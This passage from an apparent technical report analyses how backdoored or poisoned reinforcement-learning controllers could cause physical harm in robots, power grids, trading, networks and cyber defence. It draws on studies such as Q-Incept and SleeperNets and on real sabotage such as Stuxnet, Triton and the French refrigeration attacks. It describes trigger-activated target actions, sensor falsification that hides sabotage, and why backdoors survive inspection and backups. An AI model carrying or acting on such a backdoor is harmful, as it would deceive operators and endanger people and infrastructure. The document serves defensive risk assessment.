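Here v is the speed of approach, F is the peak force and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the moving mass of the robot and m₂ is the mass of the body part it pushes. For a chest with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg, and a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the peak force in newtons is about 447 times the speed in metres per second.

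*Cobot Safety*, an industry guide, puts the chest limit at 140 N for clamping and about twice that for a brief impact. At 0.25 m/s, the arm in the example would hit with 112 N, well below the limit for an impact. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, cites this speed as the recommended maximum while someone is programming a robot. At four times that speed, 1 m/s, the force would also be four times as high, at 447 N, which is well above the limit. Quadrupling the robot's mass instead would raise the force by only 58%.

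Clamping is more dangerous than a bump because the person cannot move away and the motors can keep pushing. OSHA's *Robotics* page lists the case of a worker who entered a robot's working area to do maintenance and was trapped between the robot and a steel safety pole. No one had tampered with that robot, but a backdoor could repeat the pushing command for as long as the trigger was present, so an arm too slow to hurt anyone by hitting them could still crush a hand against a table.

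A robot's tool can affect the risk of injury more than the strength of its arm does. A force of 50 N spread over 1 cm² is a firm push, but on a blade tip of 1 mm² it produces 100 times the pressure. A force limit that protects people from a padded gripper would therefore not protect them from the blade. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots raised this problem in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether a weak robot is acceptable if it handles a knife.

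A robot's speed and force limits do not apply to a load it drops. A 5 kg part that falls 1 m lands with about 49 joules, more than 150 times the energy of the 10 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s. The industrial arms in the study by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues dropped only light items such as screws and solder wire. A heavy casting released early in the same way could break the foot of someone standing below.

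A fixed arm has a limited reach, so a fence can keep people out of range. Within that range, an arm moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in half a second, too little time for most people to notice the movement and step back. A mobile robot has no fixed range, so if its target action is to approach people, as in the simulated Go1, standing further away only delays the contact.

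## Power grids, markets and computer networks

A wrong command on a power grid can cut off people hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a robot arm can only hurt people within its reach. When power can no longer flow through one line, it moves to others and can overload them. Harm also spreads through markets, where one firm's trades change prices for everyone, and through computer networks, where one infected machine can infect the next. The total damage can therefore be much larger than the damage from the first wrong action.

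### How one switch can cause a blackout

Suppose three identical lines run side by side from a power station to a city. Each is rated at 100 MW, the most it can carry continuously without overheating. Together they carry 240 MW, or 80 MW each. A compromised controller then opens the switch on one of them.

The city still draws 240 MW, so the other two lines must now carry 120 MW each. This happens almost instantly because electricity divides among all connected paths. The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so each line now produces 2.25 times as much heat. The metal expands and the lines sag. A protective relay, a device that monitors a line, eventually disconnects one of them to prevent damage. The last line then has to carry 240 MW, more than twice its rating. Its relay soon disconnects it too, so the city loses its entire 240 MW supply after the controller switched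 off a single line carrying 80 MW.

A bad dispatch command, which sets how much each power station generates, can set up the same cascade without operating any switches. Suppose the lines carry only 180 MW and a power station inside the city supplies the other 60 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and there is no cascade. But if a controller shuts down the city's own station, the lines have to carry 240 MW. The city still has power, but the next line failure, whatever its cause, starts a cascade.

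With n identical lines of rating c, the load L can survive the loss of any one line only if

L ≤ (n − 1)c

In the example, the limit is 200 MW. Grid operators call this requirement the N−1 criterion and plan their grids to meet it. On a grid that meets the criterion, a single bad switching command should not start a cascade. An attacker would need to send a second command, or to act when maintenance or heavy demand had already used up the spare capacity.

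Operators can also stop a cascade partway. If they cut off 40 MW of demand while the two remaining lines are heating up, each line carries 100 MW and five-sixths of the load keeps its supply.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how a grid failure can speed up. According to the US–Canadian task force that investigated it, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected over about 35 minutes. A fourth line overloaded and disconnected about 25 minutes later. Within about seven more minutes, the blackout had spread across an area where 50 million people lived. Nobody had tampered with the grid. Operators could still have cut demand during the early failures, but faulty alarm software left them unaware of the problem.

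### Attacks on agents that run a simulated grid

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues tested whether RL agents can stop such a cascade. They attacked agents that had done well in Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which agents operate a simulated grid. The agents can change how lines connect at substations and how much power the generators produce. Each step represents five minutes, and a run lasts up to three days unless a blackout ends it sooner.

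The researchers trained a second agent, the adversary, to disconnect power lines, and rewarded it when the first agent did badly. It could attack at most once every 50 steps and choose from only about a sixth of the lines. They also excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. Even so, a single attack by the trained adversary caused a blackout in most runs.

The table shows how long the grid kept running on average. The KAIST and PARL agents had each won a 2020 contest.

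| Agent and grid | No attack | Random line cuts | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST agent, small grid | 68 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| KAIST agent, larger grid | 62 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| PARL agent, larger grid | 72 hours | 8.7 hours | 35 minutes |

On the larger grid, cutting random lines harmed the KAIST agent almost as much as cutting chosen ones, so its weakness was mostly that it could not cope with losing lines in general. The choice of line mattered far more for the PARL agent.

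In one run, the adversary cut a line, and another overloaded one step later. After six steps, or half an hour, the grid became unstable, and a blackout soon followed. A human operator might have had time to intervene, but the agent did not find a way to redistribute the power.

Keeping an agent secret offered little protection, because an adversary trained against the KAIST agent also cut the average survival of the third-placed agent from the same contest from 451 steps to 98. The third-placed agent scored much lower than the KAIST agent in ordinary operation but lasted more than five times as long under this attack.

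Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent while the adversary attacked it. Its average survival under attack rose from about 4 hours to 28, and it had no blackouts in the ten test scenarios when it was not attacked. Most three-day runs under attack would still have ended early.

The agents in the experiment had no backdoor, and the attacker needed some other way to disconnect the lines. But the agents can disconnect lines themselves, so an agent with a backdoor could make the harmful disconnection and then fail to correct it.

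### Attacks through demand

A grid has to match generation to consumption from moment to moment. If consumption suddenly exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. An attacker who controls enough appliances or batteries can cause such an imbalance. Engineers call this a load-altering attack.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studied attacks on an RL agent that charges and discharges a battery in one simulated building. The attacks falsified the agent's sensor readings but did not tamper with its training, so they were not backdoor attacks.

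When not under attack, the agent reduced the building's electricity consumption to 88% of what it would have been without the agent. Two attacks changed about 99% of the agent's actions but raised consumption only to 91% and 93%, because many of the wrong actions were close to the right ones. A third attack pushed the agent towards the worst possible action and raised consumption to 327%, but it changed temperature readings by several degrees at a time, which would have been easy to notice. The team's new method made smaller changes to the readings and raised consumption to 124% for a different type of agent.

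Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that blacking out a grid would take many buildings or a very large consumer, such as an industrial park. They cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could, with the right timing, cause cascading failures. An attacker could gain that kind of control by compromising a policy shared by many batteries. If 100,000 home batteries all switched at once from supplying 5 kW each to drawing 5 kW each, the grid would be short by 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

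Tampering with training can also disturb electricity demand. *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (2023) examines a programme that learns how customers respond when asked to change their electricity use. In a simulation of New York University's microgrid, a small local grid, poisoning the learning process caused sudden swings in demand. The grid's frequency rose to 1.8% above normal in one case and fell to 1.9% below normal in another. Protective relays may act on a drop of less than 1%, so these swings could cut the microgrid off from the main grid.

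Uncompromised controllers can worsen a disturbance that a compromised one starts. In simulations from *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022), one malicious agent made the local voltage oscillate. The other controllers responded to the changing voltage and began to oscillate with the same rhythm, which amplified the disturbance enough that the attacker needed only one compromised agent.

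### A backdoor in a grid forecast

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in a forecasting model rather than an RL agent. The model forecasts solar power and other local energy sources for the next day, and optimisation software uses the forecast to plan how to run a local distribution network. The team describes its work as the first to identify a backdoor threat in power system operation.

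The researchers ran each plan against what the sun and the customers actually did in their data. They measured how far the result fell short of the best possible plan and how often the voltage left its permitted range. These are averages over four test networks:

| Task | Shortfall, clean model | Shortfall, backdoor triggered | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, backdoor triggered |
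|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Dispatch of batteries and purchased power | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric cars | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

Voltage violations became four to six times as common in the first two tasks and more than three times as common in the third, but their rate remained below 1%. In the two dispatch tasks, most of the measured harm was extra cost.

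In one case, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the network's battery stored too little energy for the evening. The operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt electric car charging. The settings of the main voltage-control equipment did not change. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not limit car charging, the software found no plan that kept the network within its limits. They consider this a severe security failure, but they did not simulate what would happen next.

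The study also found that an older attack produced a larger forecast error than the new one but a smaller loss, because its errors came at times when they mattered less.

### What RL commands in grid control rooms

A backdoored policy can disconnect a power line only if the control room allows it to. So far, transmission control rooms seem to use RL mostly for advice or experiments. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes one of the closest approaches to real use, in which RL software was installed in the control centre of the power company in Jiangsu, China. The software exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes and proposed ways to regulate voltage and reduce losses. The published evidence comes from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, so it does not establish that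 the agent ran the grid unsupervised.

An operator who approves each command might still accept a harmful one. The larger grid that Pan and colleagues used had 36 substations, 59 lines and about 10²¹ possible arrangements, so nobody could judge an unusual command from experience alone.

Batteries and building equipment often run without anyone approving each command. Each unit controls much less power than a transmission switch, but a compromised policy could reach many of them without going through a grid control room. Intruders have attacked grids in Ukraine and Poland without using a compromised RL policy.

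### Trading at the wrong speed

Banks including JPMorgan and Royal Bank of Canada have used RL to execute orders, for example by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones so that it moves the price less. An agent doing this can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake.

Such a mistake proved expensive on 1 August 2012 for Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. It was an accident in ordinary software and involved no attacker or RL. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. On the eighth, a signal meant to activate the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. That function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges.

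In 45 minutes, the servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well.

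A position limit restricts how much a firm or an account can hold. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit could not automatically stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second. If the orders had stopped there and Knight had lost the same 7% on its holdings, it would have lost about $140,000.

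Exchanges can also halt trading in a stock when its price moves too far too quickly. A halt gives people time to find the fault and keeps other trading programs from reacting to a false price, but it does less to protect the firm that made the mistake. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by more than 10%. A halt triggered by a 10% move could therefore have left most of the 154 stocks trading while Knight's losses grew.

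Position limits and trading halts would also restrict a backdoored agent. In the SleeperNets simulation of bitcoin trading, the agent always obeyed the trigger, but a position limit would have capped its exposure. A patient attacker could still profit by making the agent trade at slightly bad prices and taking the other side of those trades, without exceeding any limit or moving the price enough to cause a halt.

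### Routing and mobile networks

An RL agent that routes data can slow a service down or cut it off by sending traffic to a congested link or to one that doesn't reach the destination. As one link fills up, other traffic has to move to other links, much as power shifts to other lines when one disconnects. However, a network can usually drop or delay the excess data without damaging the cables.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) discusses mobile networks in which RL applications can divide up radio capacity, schedule traffic and manage the handover of moving phones from one mast to the next. A compromised application could favour some users, starve others of capacity, or drop calls, including emergency calls. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) proposes a way to detect backdoors in these applications and remove their effect.

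A network fault can also disable the tools needed to repair it. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command at Facebook accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A checking program should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours, partly because engineers had lost the remote access and internal tools they normally used to fix such problems. No RL agent was involved, but one that controlled routing could have the same effect.

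### Cyber defence

An RL agent for cyber defence watches for intruders and decides which computers to isolate, repair or reconnect. A compromised agent could cut off healthy machines, block legitimate users or ignore an intruder.

An uncompromised agent can defend a computer network well in simulation. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley and Highnam (2024) trained one to protect 13 computers in three connected parts of a network. It reliably defended them against two kinds of automated attacker, one of which knew the network's layout in advance.

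*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the simulated network in CAGE-2 as that of a small company. The Q-Incept backdoor was designed to make the agent in CAGE-2 do nothing, and it had a success rate of 93%. When Rathbun and colleagues halved the amount of tampering, the success rate fell to 31%. They suspected that this backdoor was hard to plant because doing nothing was always a poor choice and the agent had many alternatives.

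The longer the defending agent stays idle, the more computers an intruder could capture. Suppose an intruder controls one computer in a network of 32 and the number doubles every hour. If the agent does nothing, the intruder will control two computers after one hour and all 32 after five.

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, measured the number of computers lost, though their attack had no trigger. Their agents defended an emulated network of 32 nodes, three of which the attacker already controlled. The agents could isolate and repair a node, reconnect it, or move the most important server elsewhere. Two clean agents of different types kept 21 and 20 nodes safe and connected to that server.

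Then, during training, the researchers falsified reports about which nodes were infected. The average number of nodes saved fell to 3.3 and 4.9, and in some runs the attacker captured the important server. When the attacker could falsify reports from only a few chosen nodes, the agents still saved fewer than half on average. Reversing some of the rewards did much less harm, because the agent still learned the right actions, but later. Changing the training so that the agent held on to actions it had found useful reduced the damage, but Han and colleagues called that result preliminary.

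### What can be undone

A company can usually reconnect an isolated computer within minutes and restore deleted files if it has an intact backup, but it cannot take back data that an intruder has copied. A defender that lets intruders in may therefore do more lasting harm than one that shuts the whole network down.

Trades are harder to reverse because someone else has usually gained from them. After Knight's accident, exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks with the most extreme price changes. Knight bore the remaining losses and needed a rescue by investors within days.

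A blackout is often reversible too, because the relays that spread a cascade also protect the equipment. After the 2003 blackout, some areas of the United States had no power for four days, but the grid did not have to be rebuilt. People who depended on electricity for medical equipment, water or cooling could still suffer permanent harm.

Recovery takes far longer if a failure destroys a large transformer. In 2024, the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for new ones. Manufacturers often build them to order, so a spare from another substation may not fit. A wrong command would normally have to get past the transformer's own protection to destroy it.

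## What real sabotage of industrial controllers shows

As of early December 2026, no backdoored RL agent is publicly known to have caused physical harm outside an experiment. But attackers have sabotaged conventional industrial controllers, which had not learned their behaviour, destroying centrifuges, blacking out part of a capital city and spoiling food in hundreds of shops. These controllers' commands reached motors, circuit breakers and heaters in the same way as a learned policy's would, so the cases are the best available evidence of what happens in a real plant when a trusted controller issues harmful commands.

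Several of the cases involve a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer. It reads sensors and operates pumps, valves or motors by following a program that an engineer wrote and other engineers can read.

### Stuxnet and its hidden condition

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It reached the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Several news organisations have reported that the United States and Israel built it together, but neither country has openly admitted it.

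The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Stuxnet altered the Siemens PLCs that controlled the centrifuges. It occasionally made them spin too fast or too slowly, then let them return to normal. It reportedly destroyed about 1,000 of them, almost a fifth of Iran's total.

The worm had spread to over 100,000 computers worldwide by late September 2010, but it did little harm to nearly all of them because it stayed inactive unless it found particular Siemens software and a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Siemens stated that none of its customers had suffered damage. Iran had bought its Siemens equipment secretly, in breach of an embargo.

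This makes Stuxnet the closest real parallel to a backdoored policy. The arrangement of equipment acted as the trigger, and the change of speed was the target action. An infected PLC in a different factory would have worked normally through any length of testing, because the trigger could not occur there. The trigger was also precise enough to prevent accidental activation, unlike those in some of the driving experiments.

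Stuxnet also hid its sabotage by showing operators values recorded during normal operation and falsifying sensor signals so that the system would not shut itself down. Operators could see that centrifuges were failing but not the abnormal speeds that caused the failures, and centrifuges sometimes break in ordinary use as well.

A backdoored policy by itself changes the commands but does not falsify the sensor readings, so if it kept a server room's fans at minimum speed, staff would see the temperature rise. To hide the harm, an attacker would also have to falsify the readings, as Stuxnet did, or choose a target action whose effects look ordinary, such as starting a compressor too often.

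### Attacks on the protection itself

In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous, using controllers separate from the ones that run the process. The attackers' malware, called Triton, could disable the safety system.

The plant shut down in June 2017 because the attackers accidentally set off the safety system. Staff blamed a mechanical problem. When the plant shut down again in August, investigators found the malware. Nobody was hurt. In 2020, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it said had built the attackers' tools.

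Disabling a safety system leads to an explosion only if the process also becomes dangerous while the protection is off, through either an ordinary fault or a second attack. A plant could therefore run for months without working protection and produce as much as before, so operators would not notice the problem from its output.

The case matters for RL because companies rely on existing safety functions to contain a policy's mistakes. Yokogawa connected its agents to the existing control system at the Fadhili gas plant for this reason. An attacker who compromised both the policy and the safety system could disable the protection and then use the policy to create the danger.

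The 2016 attack on Kyiv also partly targeted protection systems. Just before midnight on 17 December, attackers opened every circuit breaker at a transmission substation outside the city. According to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, this cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that time of night. The outage lasted just over an hour.

The security company Dragos later examined the substation's logs and concluded that the attackers had also planned to cause physical damage. An hour after opening the breakers, they disabled the computers that staff used to monitor the station. They then tried to disable four protective relays without the operators noticing. If the staff had switched the equipment back on without working relays, a surge of current could have injured engineers and caused damage that took weeks or months to repair. The staff's attempt to restore power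 would have caused the damage, as in the model chemical plant, where the operator's correction overloads the scrubber.

This last step failed because the attackers sent the commands to the wrong address. The staff may also have restored power sooner than the attackers expected.

In both attacks, a mistake by the attackers helped prevent worse harm. The physical outcomes, two plant shutdowns and a short blackout, therefore understate the danger.

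### Many sites at once

Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. A month later, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The attackers damaged the equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the wind and solar farms. The companies lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. However, losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time, because their combined output was too small.

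The attackers also targeted a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. They had stolen information from its network months earlier, and now tried to erase the data on its computers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt.

The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes how the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down at about 7 a.m. The operators began resetting the PLCs and restoring their programs from backups at about 7.30, while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

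The plant's managers at first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way that day, and they reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents. Its analysis took more than three months, partly because resetting the PLCs had erased their logs.

In October 2026, attackers caused physical losses at many more sites. The French finance minister told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The New Indian Express' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026). The attackers used the defrost function, which every such refrigeration system needs because ice builds up on the cooling equipment. Normally, the controller regularly warms the equipment briefly to melt the ice. Xinhua's *France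 : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), which relays a French television report, describes how the attackers made the defrosting continuous and set the target temperature to 50°C.

Heating spoils food faster than a simple loss of cooling. The cold store in the earlier example took 2.6 hours to warm from 3°C to 8°C with its cooling off. If a heater drove the same store towards 50°C, with the same 10-hour time constant, the temperature would be

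T(t) = 50 − 47e^(−t/10)

It would reach 8°C after about 1.1 hours (t = 10 ln(47/42)). A shop's refrigerator holds much less than a cold store, so it would probably warm up sooner. The attack also came overnight from a Sunday to a Monday, when few staff were there to notice.

Early estimates put the losses at up to several million euros. If the total were €5 million, each affected shop would have lost about €7,000 on average. That is modest for one supermarket, but one type of command caused these losses at hundreds of shops on the same night. The attack may also have endangered people. The Irish Times' *Hackers heat up hundreds of French supermarket fridges* (2026) reported fires, and the Paris prosecutor's office was investigating possible fires along with the spoiled food.

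Most of the affected controllers came from one manufacturer, Danfoss, which made the attack a common-cause failure. However, Poireault (2026) reported in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that at least two French supermarkets with controllers from another maker also had food stocks disrupted. YAC News reported in *Cyberattacks sabotage supermarket refrigeration across Europe* (2026) that by 2 November attackers had also set freezers to 50°C in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland, Estonia and Luxembourg.

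### What separated access from damage

In almost all of these cases, the attackers got into equipment that controlled or protected a physical process, but the results ranged from no loss of production to the destruction of about 1,000 machines.

Knowledge of the process explains part of the difference. Stuxnet's makers had to know which equipment Natanz used, how fast its centrifuges normally ran and what would break them. The worm had been in development since at least 2005. The attackers in Poland mostly disabled equipment, which requires less knowledge. A wind turbine that loses contact with the grid company can keep running safely. The supermarket attackers needed very little knowledge because the contents of any refrigerator spoil when they get warm.

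Attackers can also gain this knowledge after they get in. On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write their tools and reading data from PLCs to learn about the plants those PLCs control. The agencies think the attackers are preparing to disrupt these plants. The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

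*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the activity has mostly been exploration and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems. He called the activity the first half of an attack and added that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". The article also reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions two weeks before the warning.

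Working protection limited the damage in several cases. The safety system in Saudi Arabia stopped the plant while the attackers were tampering with that system, and the relays in Kyiv stayed in service. But protection can fail along with the controller if both depend on the same readings. At Natanz, Stuxnet falsified the sensor signals that the automatic shutdown relied on, so the shutdown did not act.

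People who could run the equipment by hand also limited the harm. Staff in Kyiv switched to manual control to restore power. In France, the attack reached 80 of the 2,000 shops in the Coopérative U chain, and its chief executive said that most of them kept their refrigeration running while others had to throw food away. Manual control requires someone on site, enough time to act and accurate readings. The operators at Natanz were on site and had time, but they saw false readings. In the driving experiments, a crash came within a few seconds even though the readings were accurate.

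How long the harm lasts depends on how quickly the operator can replace what was lost. Technicians at Natanz quickly installed new centrifuges, and the interruption to enrichment was probably short. The smaller Polish plant had saved copies of its PLC programs, which shortened the outage. If the attackers in Kyiv had destroyed a large transformer, the operator might have waited years for a new one.

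### Would anyone poison a policy?

A saboteur today usually has easier options than poisoning. Danfoss said most of the refrigeration systems in the French attack were older products that no longer received updates. A US agency had warned about weaknesses in the company's controllers the year before, and researchers had counted over 2,700 such controllers reachable from the internet (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Whether the attackers used those weaknesses is unknown. The Siemens warning suggests that such attacks are also getting easier, since AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write the tools.

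Poisoning a policy takes longer than direct sabotage and can fail at more points. The attacker has to reach the training data, the simulator or the training computer long before any harm occurs. After that, the company has to put the policy into service, the backdoor has to survive any later training, and the attacker has to present the trigger. If each of these three steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed one time in eight. An intruder who is already inside a plant's network, like those in Poland, can skip all three.

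The policy may also control too little to be worth compromising. In power grids, RL seems to be mostly advisory or experimental, and in many cooling systems it only proposes targets for a conventional controller. Engineers also tend to watch a new policy closely, but that supervision may not last. The operator of the Chinese server rooms gradually gave its policy control of every cooling unit, and it could have done the same with a backdoored policy.

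A backdoor, however, needs no network connection at the moment it causes harm. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant explored its network for about a week and were connected for nearly five hours on the day of the shutdown. Anyone who had noticed the connection and cut it early enough could have prevented the shutdown. The US agencies recommend keeping PLCs off the internet, installing updates and looking for unusual connections. These measures could help protect the computers on which a company trains its policies, but they would not stop a finished policy that receives its trigger through a camera.

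But the attacker still has to get the trigger in front of the sensors. This is easy on a public road, where anyone can drive near the victim. In a fenced chemical plant, it might take an accomplice on site or the kind of network intrusion the backdoor was meant to avoid.

A backdoor is also harder to find by inspection. Researchers took Stuxnet's code apart and worked out what equipment it targeted. In a neural network, no line of code contains the trigger or the target action. The behaviour comes from many numbers acting together, and those same numbers also make the policy good at its normal job. Security software like that at the large Polish plant looks for programs that do not belong on a computer or that behave suspiciously, but a backdoored policy is the program the company meant to install.

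For the same reason, some standard remedies would fail. The US agencies advise owners to compare the software on each PLC with a trusted backup. If someone had poisoned a policy during training, the backup would contain the backdoor too, so the comparison would show no difference. The smaller Polish plant recovered by loading saved programs. If its controller had been a backdoored policy, this would have restored the backdoor. The operators would have needed a controller from a different source, such as the PID loops that the policy had replaced.

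Poisoning can also give an attacker the knowledge of the process that Stuxnet's makers had to gather separately. A training simulator or a set of operating records describes how the plant responds to commands. A dishonest simulator developer would already have this information and could test harmful commands on the simulator in private. If the simulator was accurate, this testing might make mistakes like those in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia less likely.

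If a company keeps a copy of its controller's policy and a record of everything the policy observed, investigators can replay the moments before an accident. They would then have an advantage over investigators in Poland, where the attackers wrecked the device they had used to enter the smaller plant and nobody could recover its data. In the replay, the copy should issue the same harmful command again, or at least assign it a high probability. Investigators could then remove details from the recorded scene one at a time to find the trigger. Without such records, the accident might look like an ordinary error by a learned controller.

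The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely, because few learned controllers run important equipment yet. Even if 100 of them had each worked for a year without sabotage, the three-over-n rule for test episodes would only put the yearly risk below about 3% per controller, and only if attacks happened at random. A real case could also go unrecognised for a long time. Stuxnet operated for about a year before anyone identified it, and staff at both the Saudi and the smaller Polish plant first mistook sabotage for an ordinary failure.

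An attacker who only wants to stop a turbine or spoil food has little reason to poison a policy while old, exposed controllers are so common. Poisoning would suit a patient attacker who already supplies data, simulators or finished models, and who wants a way to cause harm that survives security updates and exists in every machine with the same policy. Stuxnet's makers spent years preparing to damage a single plant, which is evidence that some attackers are this patient. More of them may target learned controllers if companies secure their networks and give policies more to control.

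## What decides how severe the harm is

The severity of the harm depends on the machine, the people near it and the systems connected to it. A compromised controller that stops the cooling in a shop spoils food, but the same command in a chemical plant can burst a distillation column and start a fire.

### Seven factors to estimate

The amount of energy or hazardous material that a controller can release limits the direct damage it can cause. Engineers can estimate the energy in joules, and the hazardous material by its quantity and how far away it could still injure people. A 1,500 kg car at 72 km/h has 300,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 5,000 times as much as the Fetch robot at its top speed.

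A controller's authority is the set of commands it can carry out without approval from a person or another controller. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's system safety standard, sorts software into five categories of control, from autonomous control (1) to no effect on safety (5). *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that software with more autonomy over a hazardous function needs more work to assure. The policy that set every fan in the Chinese server rooms would be close to category 1, while a policy in shadow mode would be in category 5.

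To judge whether an intervention would come in time, an engineer can divide the time until the system becomes unsafe by the time needed to detect the problem, react and correct it. If the ratio is below 1, the intervention comes too late. The ratio can vary within one attack. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulated line of cars in which an attacker compromised three at once. One collision came after 5 seconds and another after 25. If intervening took 10 seconds, the ratios would be 0.5 and 2.5, so only the later collision could be prevented.

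Switching off the compromised controller may not be enough. As Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory*, some systems are safe only while something controls them continuously. For these systems, the time needed to intervene includes the time it takes to hand control to a replacement.

The average number of people exposed is the number who come within reach of the harm, multiplied by the share of time each spends there. If four workers each spend two hours a day beside a robot, the average over the whole day is a third of a person. An attacker can wait until all four are there, so the maximum matters as well as the average.

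Spread is the total loss divided by the loss at the point of attack. In the earlier example of three power lines, opening one line that carried 80 MW cut the city's supply by 240 MW, so the spread was three. A controller in a grid control centre could affect far more, because such a centre may oversee thousands of substations and dozens of power stations, according to Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) in *CCE Phase 1*, a guide from Idaho National Laboratory. Harm can also spread through road traffic. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019) reports simulations in which a fairly low density of hacked, stationary cars brought all traffic to a halt. It uses the same model to estimate how many hacked cars in Manhattan would cause gridlock across the city and make emergency services harder to reach.

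The number of copies is how many machines run the same policy, multiplied by the share that the trigger can reach at once. Having many copies also slows down repairs. Freeman and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that uses one supplier's device at every site. If an attacker compromised all the devices, the company might not have enough staff to replace them.

Reversibility measures the time and money needed to restore what was lost. Permanent losses, such as deaths, are counted separately. Freeman and colleagues also ask whether the owner could trust the system again after repairing it. A poisoned policy is hard to trust again because its backups contain the backdoor too.

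Their guide scores an event's effects at 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria, including the area affected, the length of the outage, safety and cost. The same cost can score higher at a small company than at a large one. These scores help an owner sort a long list of possible events. But adding up scores for the seven factors could mislead, because one factor can cancel another, as when a toxic release reaches nobody.

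### Five systems compared

In this table, E marks an entry based on an experiment, a real incident or a published specification. J marks a judgement or an assumed typical value.

| Factor | Cooling controller | Warehouse robot | Road vehicle | Grid dispatcher | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or material | Little (J) | 57 joules for a Fetch robot (E) | 300,000 joules at 72 km/h (J) | A region's power supply (J) | Hot, pressurised or toxic contents (J) |
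| Authority | Every fan and valve in a room (E) | Wheels and arm (E) | Steering, throttle and brakes (E) | Mostly proposals (E) | Direct control of one process in a gas plant (E) |
| Time to unsafe state | Up to 1¾ hours in a simulated warehouse (E) | About a second (J) | 1 to 25 seconds in simulations (E) | About half an hour in one simulated run (E) | Minutes, or seconds if already near a limit (J) |
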